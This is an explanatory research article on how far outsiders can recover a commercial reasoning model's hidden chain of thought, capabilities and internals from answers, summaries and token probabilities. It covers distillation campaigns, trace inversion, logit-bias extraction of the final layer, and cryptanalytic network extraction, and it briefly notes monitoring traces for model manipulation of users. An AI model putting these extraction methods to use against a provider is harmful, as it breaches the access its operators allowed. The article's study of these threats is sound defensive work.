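# Can a model's intermediate computation stay hidden when its final outputs are public?

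## What do AI providers hide, what do they show, and why?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes working notes, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Given a proof or a software bug, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result, and sometimes starts over before writing the reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to reasoning models over the internet. They send customers the reply but not the trace. Customers get at most a short account of the trace, called a reasoning summary.

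But the reply, the summary, the response time and the bill all depend on the trace, and anyone who pays for access can study them. How much they reveal depends a lot on what that person wants to know.

### From the question to the bill

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a customer asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

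The provider's software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network passes each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it holds a list of numbers for that token, called the hidden state. In a large model this list has thousands of entries, and the customer sees none of them.

The network uses its last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If z_i is the logit of token i, the probability that token i comes next is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one. Some services show customers the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. Others limit even customers' control over the draw. For example, the newer Claude models don't let customers change the temperature,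 a setting that makes the draw more or less random.

In this loop, the network produces the trace first and then the reply. It generates both in the same way, and the trace is part of its input as it writes the reply. The provider's software separates private text from public text only afterwards, by sorting the output into blocks and withholding the trace.

A different model then reads the trace and writes the summary, which the reasoning model never receives. In Anthropic's example, the summary is a few lines of Euclid's algorithm, starting from 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147 and working down to a remainder of zero. The reply gives the answer, 21, and explains the method. The summary of such a small calculation may well contain everything of interest in the trace, but the summary of a long proof can't.

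Anthropic charges for every token of the reasoning trace, whether or not the customer asked for a summary, so the billed count doesn't match the visible text. OpenAI's guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage record with 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning. The customer can read the other 162, about one in seven of the output tokens they paid for. OpenAI says a trace usually runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and customers notice longer traces as longer waits. These token counts and delays are side channels, which are sources of information other than the output the provider meant to send.

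Customers have what researchers call black-box access. They can send inputs and see outputs, but they can't see the network's weights (the numbers set by training) or its intermediate computations.

### Four things an outsider might recover

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) describe a model that takes a question x and produces a trace t, then an answer y. An outsider gets y and perhaps a summary b that is much shorter than t. "Recovering the reasoning" from these could mean several things.

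- Recovering the exact trace means getting t itself, word for word. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from July 2026, manipulated conversations with the company's models to draw this text out.
- The gist is the line of argument in t, in whatever wording. Zhang and colleagues generated a long, plausible piece of working for a problem about vectors from nothing but the question and the answer and summary that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had returned.
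- The capability is the skill that the trace supports. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, improved a model's reasoning with data that current services readily give out, and the improvement matched what full hidden traces would have brought.
- Facts about the internals concern the network and not any one trace. An example is the number of entries in each hidden state, which output probabilities can give away.

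Someone who has the exact trace also has the gist, but not the other way round. For example, a good paraphrase of a trace's argument will leave out any password the trace contains. A competitor who only wants a model that is better at mathematics may need neither the exact words nor the true line of argument.

That competitor's method is distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Traditionally, according to LawAI, an institute for research on law and AI, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all the possible outputs, not just from the correct answer. The word now also covers what a customer can do with ordinary access, which is to put many questions to the teacher, keep the replies (and the traces, where available), and adjust the student until it assigns that text a high probability.

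Distillation is itself a legitimate technique. AI companies distill their own large models to make small, cheap ones. They also distill each other's models, and according to LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done some of this with OpenAI's. Providers object to copying without permission. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regarded the Chinese campaigns they had detected as a breach of their terms of service.

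An outsider who wants to train on a teacher model's reasoning traces but cannot see them can use a surrogate model whose reasoning is visible. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, and a much weaker relative with 1.5 billion parameters. In a method called trace inversion, they collected a surrogate's traces, had another model summarize them, and trained a third model to reconstruct each trace from the question, summary and answer. They could then run the third model on the answers and summaries of a teacher whose traces they had never seen.

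Rebuilt traces can be judged by their fidelity, meaning how closely they match the real ones, or by their usefulness, meaning how much a student model learns from them. Zhang and colleagues measured fidelity against DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public. With the weak surrogate, the rebuilt traces scored about 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens that penalizes both invented and missing ones. Part of that score reflects the many tokens that any two texts about the same problem share, since a general-purpose model instructed to write a trace, without special training, already scored 35. The results for usefulness were much stronger. A student from Meta's Llama family scored 52.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after training on traces that the full DeepSeek-R1, acting as the surrogate, helped rebuild from GPT-5.4 mini's outputs. It scored 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4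 mini's answers and summaries alone. In some experiments the rebuilt traces taught better than real ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the backtracking and dead ends in real reasoning.

The two measures also differ in who can take them. Anyone can train a student and test it, but scoring fidelity requires the real trace. When a model hides its reasoning, outsiders can therefore get only indirect evidence about fidelity.

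### How hiding became normal

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was the first widely sold model to hide long reasoning from its users. The developer Simon Willison read the documentation that week and, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, singled out the new "reasoning tokens", which customers paid for but could not see. Requests could take from a few seconds to several minutes.

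In January 2025, DeepSeek instead released R1, a model that showed its whole reasoning trace, and published the weights too. Researchers assembled public collections of R1's reasoning, such as OpenThoughts-114k, in which each entry pairs a question with R1's trace and answer. Anyone studying a closed model could now use R1 as a capable surrogate and its traces as training text, and no American company could later withdraw either.

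The American companies did not follow DeepSeek's example. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, its service returned a summary of the trace instead of the full text, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Willison found it frustrating that customers would still pay for the full trace. Anthropic still returned summaries by default, and it made their opening lines more detailed to help developers refine their prompts, but its newer models return no reasoning text by default.

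### What the providers show now

According to Anthropic's current guide, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, no setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Developers can ask for a summary; otherwise they receive an empty field and an encrypted copy of the trace, which their software sends back unread on the next turn. A setting still in testing leaves the reasoning blank and shows only summaries of the brief progress notes that the model writes between actions during a long task. Prompts that try to make the model write out its internal reasoning in the reply may be refused, and Anthropic has a separate error category for these refusals, "reasoning_extraction".

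OpenAI's policy is similar. It does not expose raw reasoning tokens, and it sends a summary only to customers who request one. For its latest reasoning models, it may require the customer's organization to verify its identity first. OpenAI's guide lists GPT-5.5 as the current model, but the hosting company Vercel includes the same summary option in instructions that use the newer GPT-6 Astra as an example. OpenAI also reports the exact number of reasoning tokens and will supply an encrypted copy of them.

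These summaries can be long. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, roughly a quarter of the length of the traces they summarize. Summaries can also contain material that the reply lacks. In OpenAI's sample, a customer asks for the capital of France and gets one short sentence in reply, but the summary is a paragraph in which the model considers adding a touch of Parisian charm and decides to be direct.

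Google's Gemini models return what the company calls thought summaries. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) lists Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among the providers that now send encrypted reasoning traces instead of readable ones. All three tell the customer how many tokens the model used for reasoning.

All three companies withhold the reasoning text and disclose its length, though they differ in details that matter to an outsider. The length is hard to hide while they charge by the token, because customers need the count to check their bills.

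### The reasons they give

Competition is the most obvious reason to hide reasoning traces. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says distillation lets a rival acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. Most of those exchanges would have been possible without visible traces. But Anthropic says Moonshot later turned to extracting and reconstructing the traces in particular, which suggests that Moonshot thought them worth the extra effort.

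Anthropic has since measured how much full traces help. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October 2026 announcement, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, while a student trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. Withholding full traces therefore hinders distillation but doesn't prevent it. Javaheri and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that the advantage of full traces lasts. They trained the student further after distillation, using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, and found that simpler data then did as well.

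The companies present copying as both a safety problem and a commercial one. A student model can pick up its teacher's abilities without the safeguards around them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) makes this argument on behalf of the industry, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) applies it to biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, has a separate section on protecting exact traces, under the heading of cyber safety. The argument is reasonable, but a company worried about its rivals would adopt the same policy anyway, so we can't tell from the policy alone which motive matters more. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the engineer O’Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for these tokens and need them, since the trace is often where an automated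 process first shows signs of going wrong.

Traces can also expose private or harmful content. A trace may repeat personal details from the prompt, results from a database search, or the confidential instructions of the business that built the application. Green and colleagues (2025) found in *Leaky Thoughts* that the traces of models working as personal assistants often contained sensitive user data, even when the final answer left it out. The person reading a trace is often not the person or business the information belongs to. For example, a shopper chatting with a store's assistant has no right to see the store's instructions or another customer's record. Panfilov and colleagues add that a trace can expose how a model decides what to refuse, or include dangerous information that the reply omits. On these risks, Anthropic's guide says only that summaries serve the purpose of "preventing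 misuse".

OpenAI gave another reason for hiding o1's reasoning traces when it launched the model. It wanted to monitor the traces for signs that a model was, for instance, trying to manipulate a user. The company argued that this requires the model to write freely, so it could not train the traces to be polite or to comply with its content policies, and it did not want to show customers the unpolished text. It also said that competitive advantage was a factor in the decision. In this argument, hiding the traces helps monitoring only indirectly, by reducing the company's temptation to clean them up. A company that could resist that temptation might not need to hide them.

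## Is there a limit in principle to what answers reveal?

Withholding a reasoning trace achieves little if the answer reveals it. Information theory sets a firm limit on how much a single short answer can reveal. An outsider with thousands of answers may have plenty of information but lack the computing power to use it.

### One answer

Call the question X, the reasoning trace Z and the answer Y. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits and calls it entropy, or H. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice among a million equally likely numbers has about 20. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has read the question. The mutual information I(Z;Y|X) is the amount by which seeing the answer then reduces that person's uncertainty about the trace. The two always satisfy

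I(Z;Y|X) ≤ H(Y|X).

An answer can't reveal more information about the trace than the answer itself contains. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Z;Y|X) equals H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z), the amount by which seeing the trace reduces uncertainty about the answer. The subtracted term can't be negative, so I(Z;Y|X) can't exceed H(Y|X).

A six-digit answer has at most a million possible values, so it carries at most about 20 bits. Suppose the trace ran to 6,000 tokens and, purely for illustration, that each token added one bit that a reader couldn't have predicted from the tokens before it. The trace then carries 6,000 bits, and someone who has seen the answer still lacks at least 5,980 of them. Seeing the answer multiplies the chance of guessing the trace word for word by at most a million, and a million times one in 2^6000 is still practically zero. A reasoning summary can reveal more, but not the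 whole trace. The summaries that Zhang and colleagues collected had a median length of 592 tokens, so at the same rate a typical one would add about 592 bits, leaving most of the trace's 6,000 bits unknown.

For many questions even 20 bits is too high. The greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, and a model that never gets such problems wrong will return 21 every time. H(Y|X) is then zero, and the answer contains no information about how the model found it. Entropy doesn't measure the work of computing, so anything that follows from the question counts as already known, even though the customer who asked it presumably doesn't know the answer.

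When the answer is a long proof, the bound no longer rules out recovering the full trace, because a 6,000-token proof could carry as many bits as the trace. But the proof need not contain the trace. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) contrast the polished proofs that a master mathematician presents with the false starts, test cases and abandoned approaches behind them. A reader of the proof learns the argument that worked, which may be most of the gist of the trace, but little about the work that led to it.

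Researchers who study monitoring use the same quantity to measure how much a model's traces reveal about its outputs, rather than the reverse. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) estimates this mutual information in experiments where a monitor reads the trace and predicts whether the output will be right. The estimate is a lower bound on the true mutual information, whereas H(Y|X) is an upper bound.

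### A good guess without the true trace

An outsider who lacks 5,980 bits can still write a convincing trace. Many of the missing bits are choices of wording and order that hardly affect the argument, and the outsider can make those choices afresh. Bayes' rule describes the best available guess:

p(z|x,y) ∝ p(z|x) p(y|x,z).

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the model would write trace z for question x, and p(y|x,z) is the probability that this trace would lead to answer y. The outsider multiplies the two for every candidate trace and rescales the products so they add up to one.

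In the greatest common divisor example, suppose an outsider believes that the model uses Euclid's algorithm three times in four and otherwise compares prime factors (1071 is 3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 462 is 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, so they share 3 and 7). Both methods almost always give 21, so after seeing that answer the outsider still puts the odds at three to one for Euclid. That guess is decent, but it comes entirely from knowing how people and models solve such problems.

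A wrong answer can reveal more than a correct one. Suppose the model had returned 3, which you get by comparing factors and overlooking the 7. If factoring produces that error once in 100 attempts and Euclid's algorithm produces it once in 10,000, the odds shift to about 33 to one in favor of factoring.

The inversion models that Zhang and colleagues trained on a surrogate's traces make guesses of this kind. A provider can't prevent such guesses by shortening its answers, because they rely mostly on the outsider's own knowledge of p(z|x). But that knowledge doesn't help with details specific to one conversation. If the trace quotes a customer's record from a private database and the answer omits it, the outsider can only invent a record.

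### Many answers

A thousand six-digit answers could carry up to 20,000 bits. They may add little information about any one trace, since the model writes a new trace for each question. But the same network produces all the answers, so an outsider might hope to work out its fixed procedure from them.

Final answers can contain enough information to find a procedure that gets most new answers right. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) analyzes procedures that produce one token at a time and end in an answer. If the true procedure is one of N candidates, then (2/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)) randomly chosen questions with their answers are enough to find a candidate that errs on at most a fraction ε of new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ. For a trillion candidates, 1% error and 99% confidence, this comes to about 6,450 answers. The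 method is to pick any candidate that agrees with all of these answers, but finding one can take an impossibly long time.

Alan Turing wrote a small program for a computer in Manchester that took a sixteen-digit number and replied with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. *How to Construct Random Functions*, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (Journal of the ACM, 1986), developed this kind of challenge into a theory. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute for anyone who holds a secret key. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs.

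Bogdanov and Rosen explain in *Pseudorandom Functions* why no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function from its outputs. In principle, a number of examples proportional to the length of the key contains enough information. But if an efficient learner could use those examples to predict the output for a new input, anyone could run it on an unknown function and check the prediction. The prediction would usually be right for a pseudorandom function and no better than chance for a random one. This test would efficiently tell the two apart, which is impossible by definition. The argument assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as does nearly all of modern cryptography.

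The 1986 construction also shows how much can depend on keeping the intermediate steps private. It uses a generator that turns a short random string into a random-looking one twice as long. The computer applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then repeats this with the string it kept for each further bit, and the last string is the output. A 40-bit input produces 39 intermediate strings, and an outsider can't work them out from any feasible number of outputs. But anyone who saw the first of these strings could compute the output for half of all possible inputs.

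So public outputs need not reveal the computation behind them, no matter how many questions an outsider asks. But a pseudorandom function is an extreme case because its outputs look like noise. People pay for language models because the models' answers make sense, and such answers have patterns that others can learn.

### Handing out code is different

An impossibility theorem may seem to contradict this. An obfuscator is software that rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Ideally, someone who holds the rewritten code could learn only what they could learn by sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2001) proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

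A simplified version of their idea is a program that contains a secret password and a secret reply. It gives the reply to anyone who enters the password. It also takes other programs as input, tries the password on them, and discloses its secrets if they return the right reply. Someone who has the code, even in scrambled form, can learn the secrets by feeding the program to itself. A customer who can only send inputs has no such program to feed in and no way to guess the password.

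The theorem therefore applies to code that someone distributes, as DeepSeek did with R1's weights, and not to a model that a company runs on its own computers. The proof relies on programs whose secrets can't be learned just by sending inputs, and Barak and colleagues show that such programs exist if one-way functions do. Even for distributed code, their result has limits. They call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether weaker kinds of obfuscation could protect useful programs.

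### A secret subset of 40 bits

Parity is a simpler problem that shows how much the intermediate steps help a learner. A machine takes a string of 40 bits and reports whether the number of 1s at certain secret positions is odd or even. The secret positions could be any subset of the 40, so there are 2^40 candidates, or about 10^12. Each answer to a random input rules out about half of the remaining candidates, and 50 answers almost always leave just one.

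Neural networks can't easily use this information. They usually learn by gradient descent, in which software calculates how small changes to the weights would affect the average error, then makes the changes that reduce it. This works when a nearly right guess scores better than one that is far off. With parity it scores no better, because a guess that is wrong about one position gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, and so does a guess that is wrong about 20.

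*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) uses an earlier theorem that bounds how much a model's gradient can depend on a secret. The variance of the gradient across the possible secrets is at most F²/N, where F limits the size of the model's gradients and N is the number of possible secrets. With 10^12 possible secrets, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically no more than a millionth of F. A learner that estimates this part by averaging over random examples needs about 10^12 of them, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples. Every statistical query learner, which uses only averages of limited precision and never compares individual examples, faces the same obstacle.

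If the machine also shows its work, an observer sees it go through the 40 positions in order and update a running result, which flips whenever a secret position holds a 1. The observer can therefore tell, for each 1 in the input, whether its position belongs to the secret subset. A random input has about 20 ones, and ten random inputs reveal the entire subset with a probability of about 96%.

Neural networks benefit from partial results too. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) used a slightly different form of working, in which the machine computes the parity of pairs of secret bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on. They proved that a simple network can learn from these partial results in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with input length. Full gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to learn from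 answers alone. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. With 32-bit inputs and only the answers, a transformer had learned nothing after more than two million training steps, but it learned the task easily once it had the partial results.

Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step if it receives the correct partial results at every stage. In their experiments with 64-bit inputs and a secret subset of 32 bits, this model succeeded, but a model trained only on answers failed. A third model, which had the partial results as targets but had to build each step on its own earlier, possibly mistaken ones, also failed until Kim and Suzuki added consistency checks.

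Yet the right method easily recovers the secret positions from these answers. Each answer is a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, with 40 unknowns that record which positions are secret. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds the subset from a few dozen answers in roughly 40³, or 64,000, operations. Someone who can choose the inputs, as a model's customers can, can find it without algebra by submitting 40 inputs, each with a single 1 in a different position, and checking each answer to see whether that position is secret.

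The difficulty therefore depends on the type of learner or on noise. If the machine gives a wrong answer one time in ten, elimination fails, because a few false equations make the whole solution wrong. Experts believe that no efficient method can solve the problem from random inputs and noisy answers when the string is long. A computer can simply try all 10^12 subsets of 40 bits, but it can't do the same for 400 bits. Choosing the inputs helps here as well, since an outsider can ask about one position many times and take the majority answer, provided the errors are independent.

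Joshi and colleagues study a machine that computes a weighted sum of the last d bits, writes a 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and a 0 otherwise, and repeats this many times. The last bit is the answer. A number of answers proportional to d² contains enough information to learn the machine's behavior. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption, no efficient algorithm, whether or not it uses gradient descent, can learn it from random questions and their answers, even if the answers contain no noise. If the steps are visible, learning is easy because each step gives a simple inequality that the weights must satisfy.

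Visible steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of step-by-step procedures with yes-or-no answers, a learner that sees the trace of steps doesn't need more examples as the trace gets longer. If it sees only the answers, the number it needs can grow in proportion to the trace's length, or at almost any slower rate, depending on the procedure.

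Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, explain why seeing traces reduces the number of examples needed. If two procedures give different answers to one question in 100, telling them apart takes about 100 answers, but only a couple of traces if their traces differ on half of all questions. In their simulations with two families of simple procedures, the number of examples needed was close to what their theory predicts.

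### Language models don't start from nothing

In these hardness results, the learner knows only which family the secret procedure belongs to and has no examples of similar work. An outsider studying a commercial language model starts with much more information. The model's traces on mathematics problems probably resemble the worked solutions in textbooks and online forums, and the public traces of DeepSeek-R1, so the outsider usually knows the general method even when the trace is hidden.

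In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of including some worked examples in training. They trained a small transformer to compute the parity of all 50 bits of a string, rather than of a secret subset. A quarter of the training examples showed the running partial results, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model's most likely response was still no more accurate than chance. They then switched to reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, and accuracy rose rapidly.

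The transformer had already learned to work through the bits, but did so only about a quarter of the time. Its answers were right when it did, but only half were right when it answered at once. Rewarding correct answers therefore favored the longer responses, and soon the model nearly always worked through the bits. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting the recipe works efficiently unless worked examples are exponentially rare. Their proof uses a stricter reward that also checks the steps.

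*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a puzzle in which the model must follow a chain of links to its end. Rewarding only the final answer can produce step-by-step reasoning, but only with suitable training data. A copier might therefore use public worked examples to teach a student model the method, then use the hidden model's answers to check the student's attempts. Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, in which reinforcement learning made up for simpler training data, also suggest this.

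But plenty of similar text isn't always enough. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) studies traces from several sources that always agree on the answer but take different steps to reach it. Even with only two sources and every trace labeled by source, learning can be as hard as breaking certain codes. The learner can imitate each source on the kind of question that source handled, but may be unable to tell which one to imitate on a new question.

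Real collections have this kind of variety. MathInstruct, for example, combines 13 sets of worked mathematics, some in prose and some as programs. The problem disappears if the learner has a modest supply of traces in one consistent style, which a single open model can provide. It also matters less if the learner may submit one attempt per source and needs only one to be right.

The hardness results would apply most directly to a model that relied on a method unlike anything in public text, with intermediate steps that another network couldn't learn from the model's answers or from ordinary practice. The theory doesn't rule out such a method. But Wies and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't say in general which tasks a network can learn from answers alone and which require the steps. For the problems people bring to commercial models, that is a question for experiments.

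## What do output probabilities reveal about a model's internals?

Someone who has only a model's answers must search for a procedure that fits them. Some services also return token probabilities, which are easier to work with because they come almost directly from the network's last layer. Ordinary algebra can recover facts about that layer from them.

### Why a network's width shows

The network's last hidden state, h, has d entries, and d is called the network's width. A matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, turns h into the logits z:

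z = W·h.

If the vocabulary has three tokens, the width is one, and the single column of W is 2, −1, 3, then the logits are 2h, −h and 3h for any number h. If the first logit is 4, the others must be −2 and 6. In a real network, W has d columns, and the logits are the sum of those columns weighted by the entries of h. All possible logit vectors therefore lie in a d-dimensional subspace of a much larger space.

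Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024. An outsider sends it 2,000 different prompts and stacks the resulting logit vectors as rows of a matrix. The rank of this matrix is the largest number of linearly independent rows. Here it is 1,024, because once the outsider has 1,024 independent vectors, every further one is a combination of those. Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, so in practice the outsider computes the matrix's singular values, which measure how far the data extends in each independent direction. The first 1,024 are substantial and the other 976 are almost zero, so the outsider can infer the width from where the values drop sharply.

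Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this on six open models and estimated the width to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 when the actual width is 768. They then found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### Two attacks on OpenAI's models

OpenAI didn't return full logit vectors. At the start of 2024 it returned the logarithms of the five highest probabilities. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number that its software adds to the logit of a chosen token before drawing the next one. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features. They gave a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed all four into the top five, next to the token R that was already the most likely. If y_i and y_R are the log-probabilities that come back for a boosted token i and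 for R, then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

This works because every log-probability is a logit minus the same normalizing term, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term. The researchers went through the vocabulary four tokens at a time and recovered the whole logit vector except for a constant added to every entry, which doesn't affect the probabilities.

OpenAI gave permission to try this on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were correct. The researchers extracted the matrix W only from the two oldest models and estimated the cost of extracting it from the others.

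| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the last two widths. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities in February 2024, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would raise the measured width. Most known models of that width have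 about 7 billion parameters, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo has a similar number of active parameters.

The upper limit of 4,650 is measured, but the exact width and total size are inferred. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which isn't a power of two. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that width is a poor guide to total size if a model activates only some of its parameters for each token.

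### What the last layer gives away

The outputs determine W only up to a linear transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix G,

(W·G)·(G⁻¹·h) = W·h,

so a network with the matrix W·G and hidden states G⁻¹·h would produce exactly the same logits. No number of queries can tell the two apart. In the example above, W has 51.2 million entries and G only about a million, so this leaves roughly 2% of the information in W undetermined.

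An outsider who has W·G can also solve for G⁻¹·h, the network's last hidden state in unknown coordinates, from the logits for a new prompt. They need the logits of only about d tokens, because those determine the logits of the rest of the vocabulary.

This layer is a small part of a model. The version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so its W holds about 131 million numbers, less than 2% of the total. A competitor can't run a model with this layer alone, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning it.

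Output probabilities can help customers check which model they are buying. The subspace of possible logits differs from model to model, and Finlayson and colleagues could tell one saved version of a small open model from the versions just before and after it. If a provider's logits change but the subspace doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. Customers could also detect a company secretly reselling an open model, unless the company had altered the model slightly.

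Anyone who has extracted the subspace can forge this signature by making up numbers that lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes one that is harder to forge. Nearly all current models rescale the last hidden state to a fixed length before multiplying it by W. The rescaled states lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. In tests on four open models, each output lay closer to its own model's ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude.

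Finding the ellipsoid would also reduce the uncertainty about W to little more than a rotation, but the data and computation needed rise steeply with width. A model of width d requires about d²/2 sets of probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, at September 2025 prices, collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The time needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded with a model of width 64, and they roughly extrapolated that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years.

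### Why earlier layers stay out of reach

The flat subspace exists because the last step is linear. The earlier steps are nonlinear, so the hidden states that enter W need not lie in a smaller subspace that would expose the layer below. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond the last step.

Researchers have extracted entire networks, but under much easier conditions. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues recovered simple classifiers by solving equations. In logistic regression, for example, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so a model with n inputs has n + 1 unknowns, and n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

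Matthew Jagielski and colleagues distinguished in 2020 between a copy that is as accurate as the original and one that computes the same function. They pursued the second kind for networks of ReLUs, units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. The output of such a network changes along straight lines, with a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. An attacker can find the bends by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output changes, and each bend exposes the weights of a unit. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the network like a cipher with the weights as its key, and extracted a network with about 100,000 parameters that classifies handwritten digits.

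Commercial language models block this approach in several ways. Their inputs are discrete tokens, so customers can't make tiny changes to them. The networks use attention, normalization, and smoother units than ReLUs, and providers round the outputs. The models are also many thousands of times larger than the networks attacked this way.

Work from 2026 has removed some of these obstacles, but not the main one. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) attacks networks that return only a label, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) doesn't require the attacker to know the network's layout. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) deals with the smooth units in language models.

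*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) has the largest target of these attacks, one block from the first layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. The block has about 9.4 million weights, under 2% of the model, and the first stage of the attack alone uses 9.4 million queries. The attacker must also feed chosen numbers directly into the block and read its raw output to high precision. A customer can do neither, because the tokenizer and other layers separate the block from the model's public inputs and outputs. Theoretical work is no further along. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) shows how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting, but by its own account has no immediate implications.

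### What providers changed

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that since 3 March 2024 the bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the reported probabilities. Customers could therefore no longer push a token of their choice into the visible list. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, OpenAI lengthened the list from five tokens to 20 at about the same time. That is still far too few for the rank calculation, which needs logits for the same set of tokens on every prompt, and that set must be larger than the network's width.

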